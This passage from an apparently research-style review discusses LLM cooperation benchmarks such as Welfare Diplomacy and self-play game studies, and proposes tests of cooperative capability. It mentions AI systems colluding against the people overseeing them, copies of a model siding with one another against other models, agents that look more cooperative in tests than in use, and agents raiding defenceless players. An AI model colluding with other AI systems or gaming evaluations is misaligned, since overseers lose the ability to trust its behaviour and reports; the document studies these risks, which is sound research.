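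The comparison fails if an agreement harms people who are not players. For example, two companies' sales agents could both score well by agreeing to keep prices high, even though the results would leave out their customers' losses. Mukobi and colleagues also worry that AI systems with better cooperative skills might collude against the people overseeing them. A welfare score therefore has to include everyone the agreement affects, or some collusion will count as success.

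**Copies of one model may cooperate unusually easily.** *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models each play single-round games with copies of themselves, without communicating, and told them that they faced the same model. On the paper's scale, 0 is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best possible joint payoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. A model that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does may conclude that both will cooperate or both will defect, and so choose to cooperate. It could not assume that an unknown partner would reason the same way.

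Similarity is a disadvantage when players need to do different things. In games that reward choosing different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible result. Nearly every model tested on the harder team games did worse than the equilibrium in most kinds of game, though the two most advanced models did not play them because of the cost. Sinishaw and colleagues compared the copies with an equilibrium, not with pairs of different models, so their results do not show how much of the success came from facing a copy.

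Welfare Diplomacy gives copies of a model different starting positions and lets them talk, which should make it easier to agree on who takes which supply centre. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* asks whether similar agents cooperate because they can guess each other's moves or because they see their interests as aligned. If copies cooperate because they see their interests as aligned, they might side with one another against different models in a mixed group, and their success in self-play would be a warning of collusion.

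**Results may not carry over from games.** Mukobi and colleagues say that it is unclear how well findings from Diplomacy apply to the real world, and that a system trained to do well on a benchmark may look more cooperative in tests than it is in use. In the Concordia contest, for example, several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the unseen ones, although both came from the same five kinds of story.

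Yadav and colleagues reply that they made cooperation easier than it usually is at work, so their results probably understate the problem. That is a good reason to take failures in easy games seriously, though success in them is still weak evidence about harder settings. But a game can also create rivalry that a workplace would not. The agents in their experiment could see one another's revenue. Hiding that revenue, public messages and the agents' own earlier notes together raised o3's output by 22%.

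### Tests that would support a claim of capability

1. **Self-play.** Researchers run enough games to estimate averages and report every player's points beside the total and root Nash welfare.
2. **Defectors.** They add one attacker, then pairs that coordinate, and run many games with each. They report the attackers' scores as well as their gains, and check whether peace returns once an attacker stops.
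3. **Unfamiliar partners.** The agent joins groups of other models, sometimes in the majority and sometimes alone. Some groups are peaceful and others stay armed until they have an agreement.
4. **Defenceless players.** The agent joins players who have disarmed and will not fight back. This tests disposition, because a capable raider could pass the other tests.
5. **Wording and payoffs.** Researchers change the wording while keeping the payoffs, then change the payoffs while keeping the wording.
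6. **A second attempt.** If the agent fails to share or defend itself, they repeat the test with direct instructions or a small reward, to see whether it was unable or unwilling.
7. **A new game.** They use rules that the agent's developers have not seen, and count losses to anyone outside the agreement.

An agent with cooperative capability should score well with copies of itself and with strangers, leave attackers with little or no gain, and adjust when the payoffs change. If it also leaves defenceless players alone when attacking them would raise its score, that is evidence of a cooperative disposition.

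Mukobi and colleagues ran versions of the first two tests on models from 2023. Researchers could try most of the others on the six-player toy board before paying for full games of Diplomacy.
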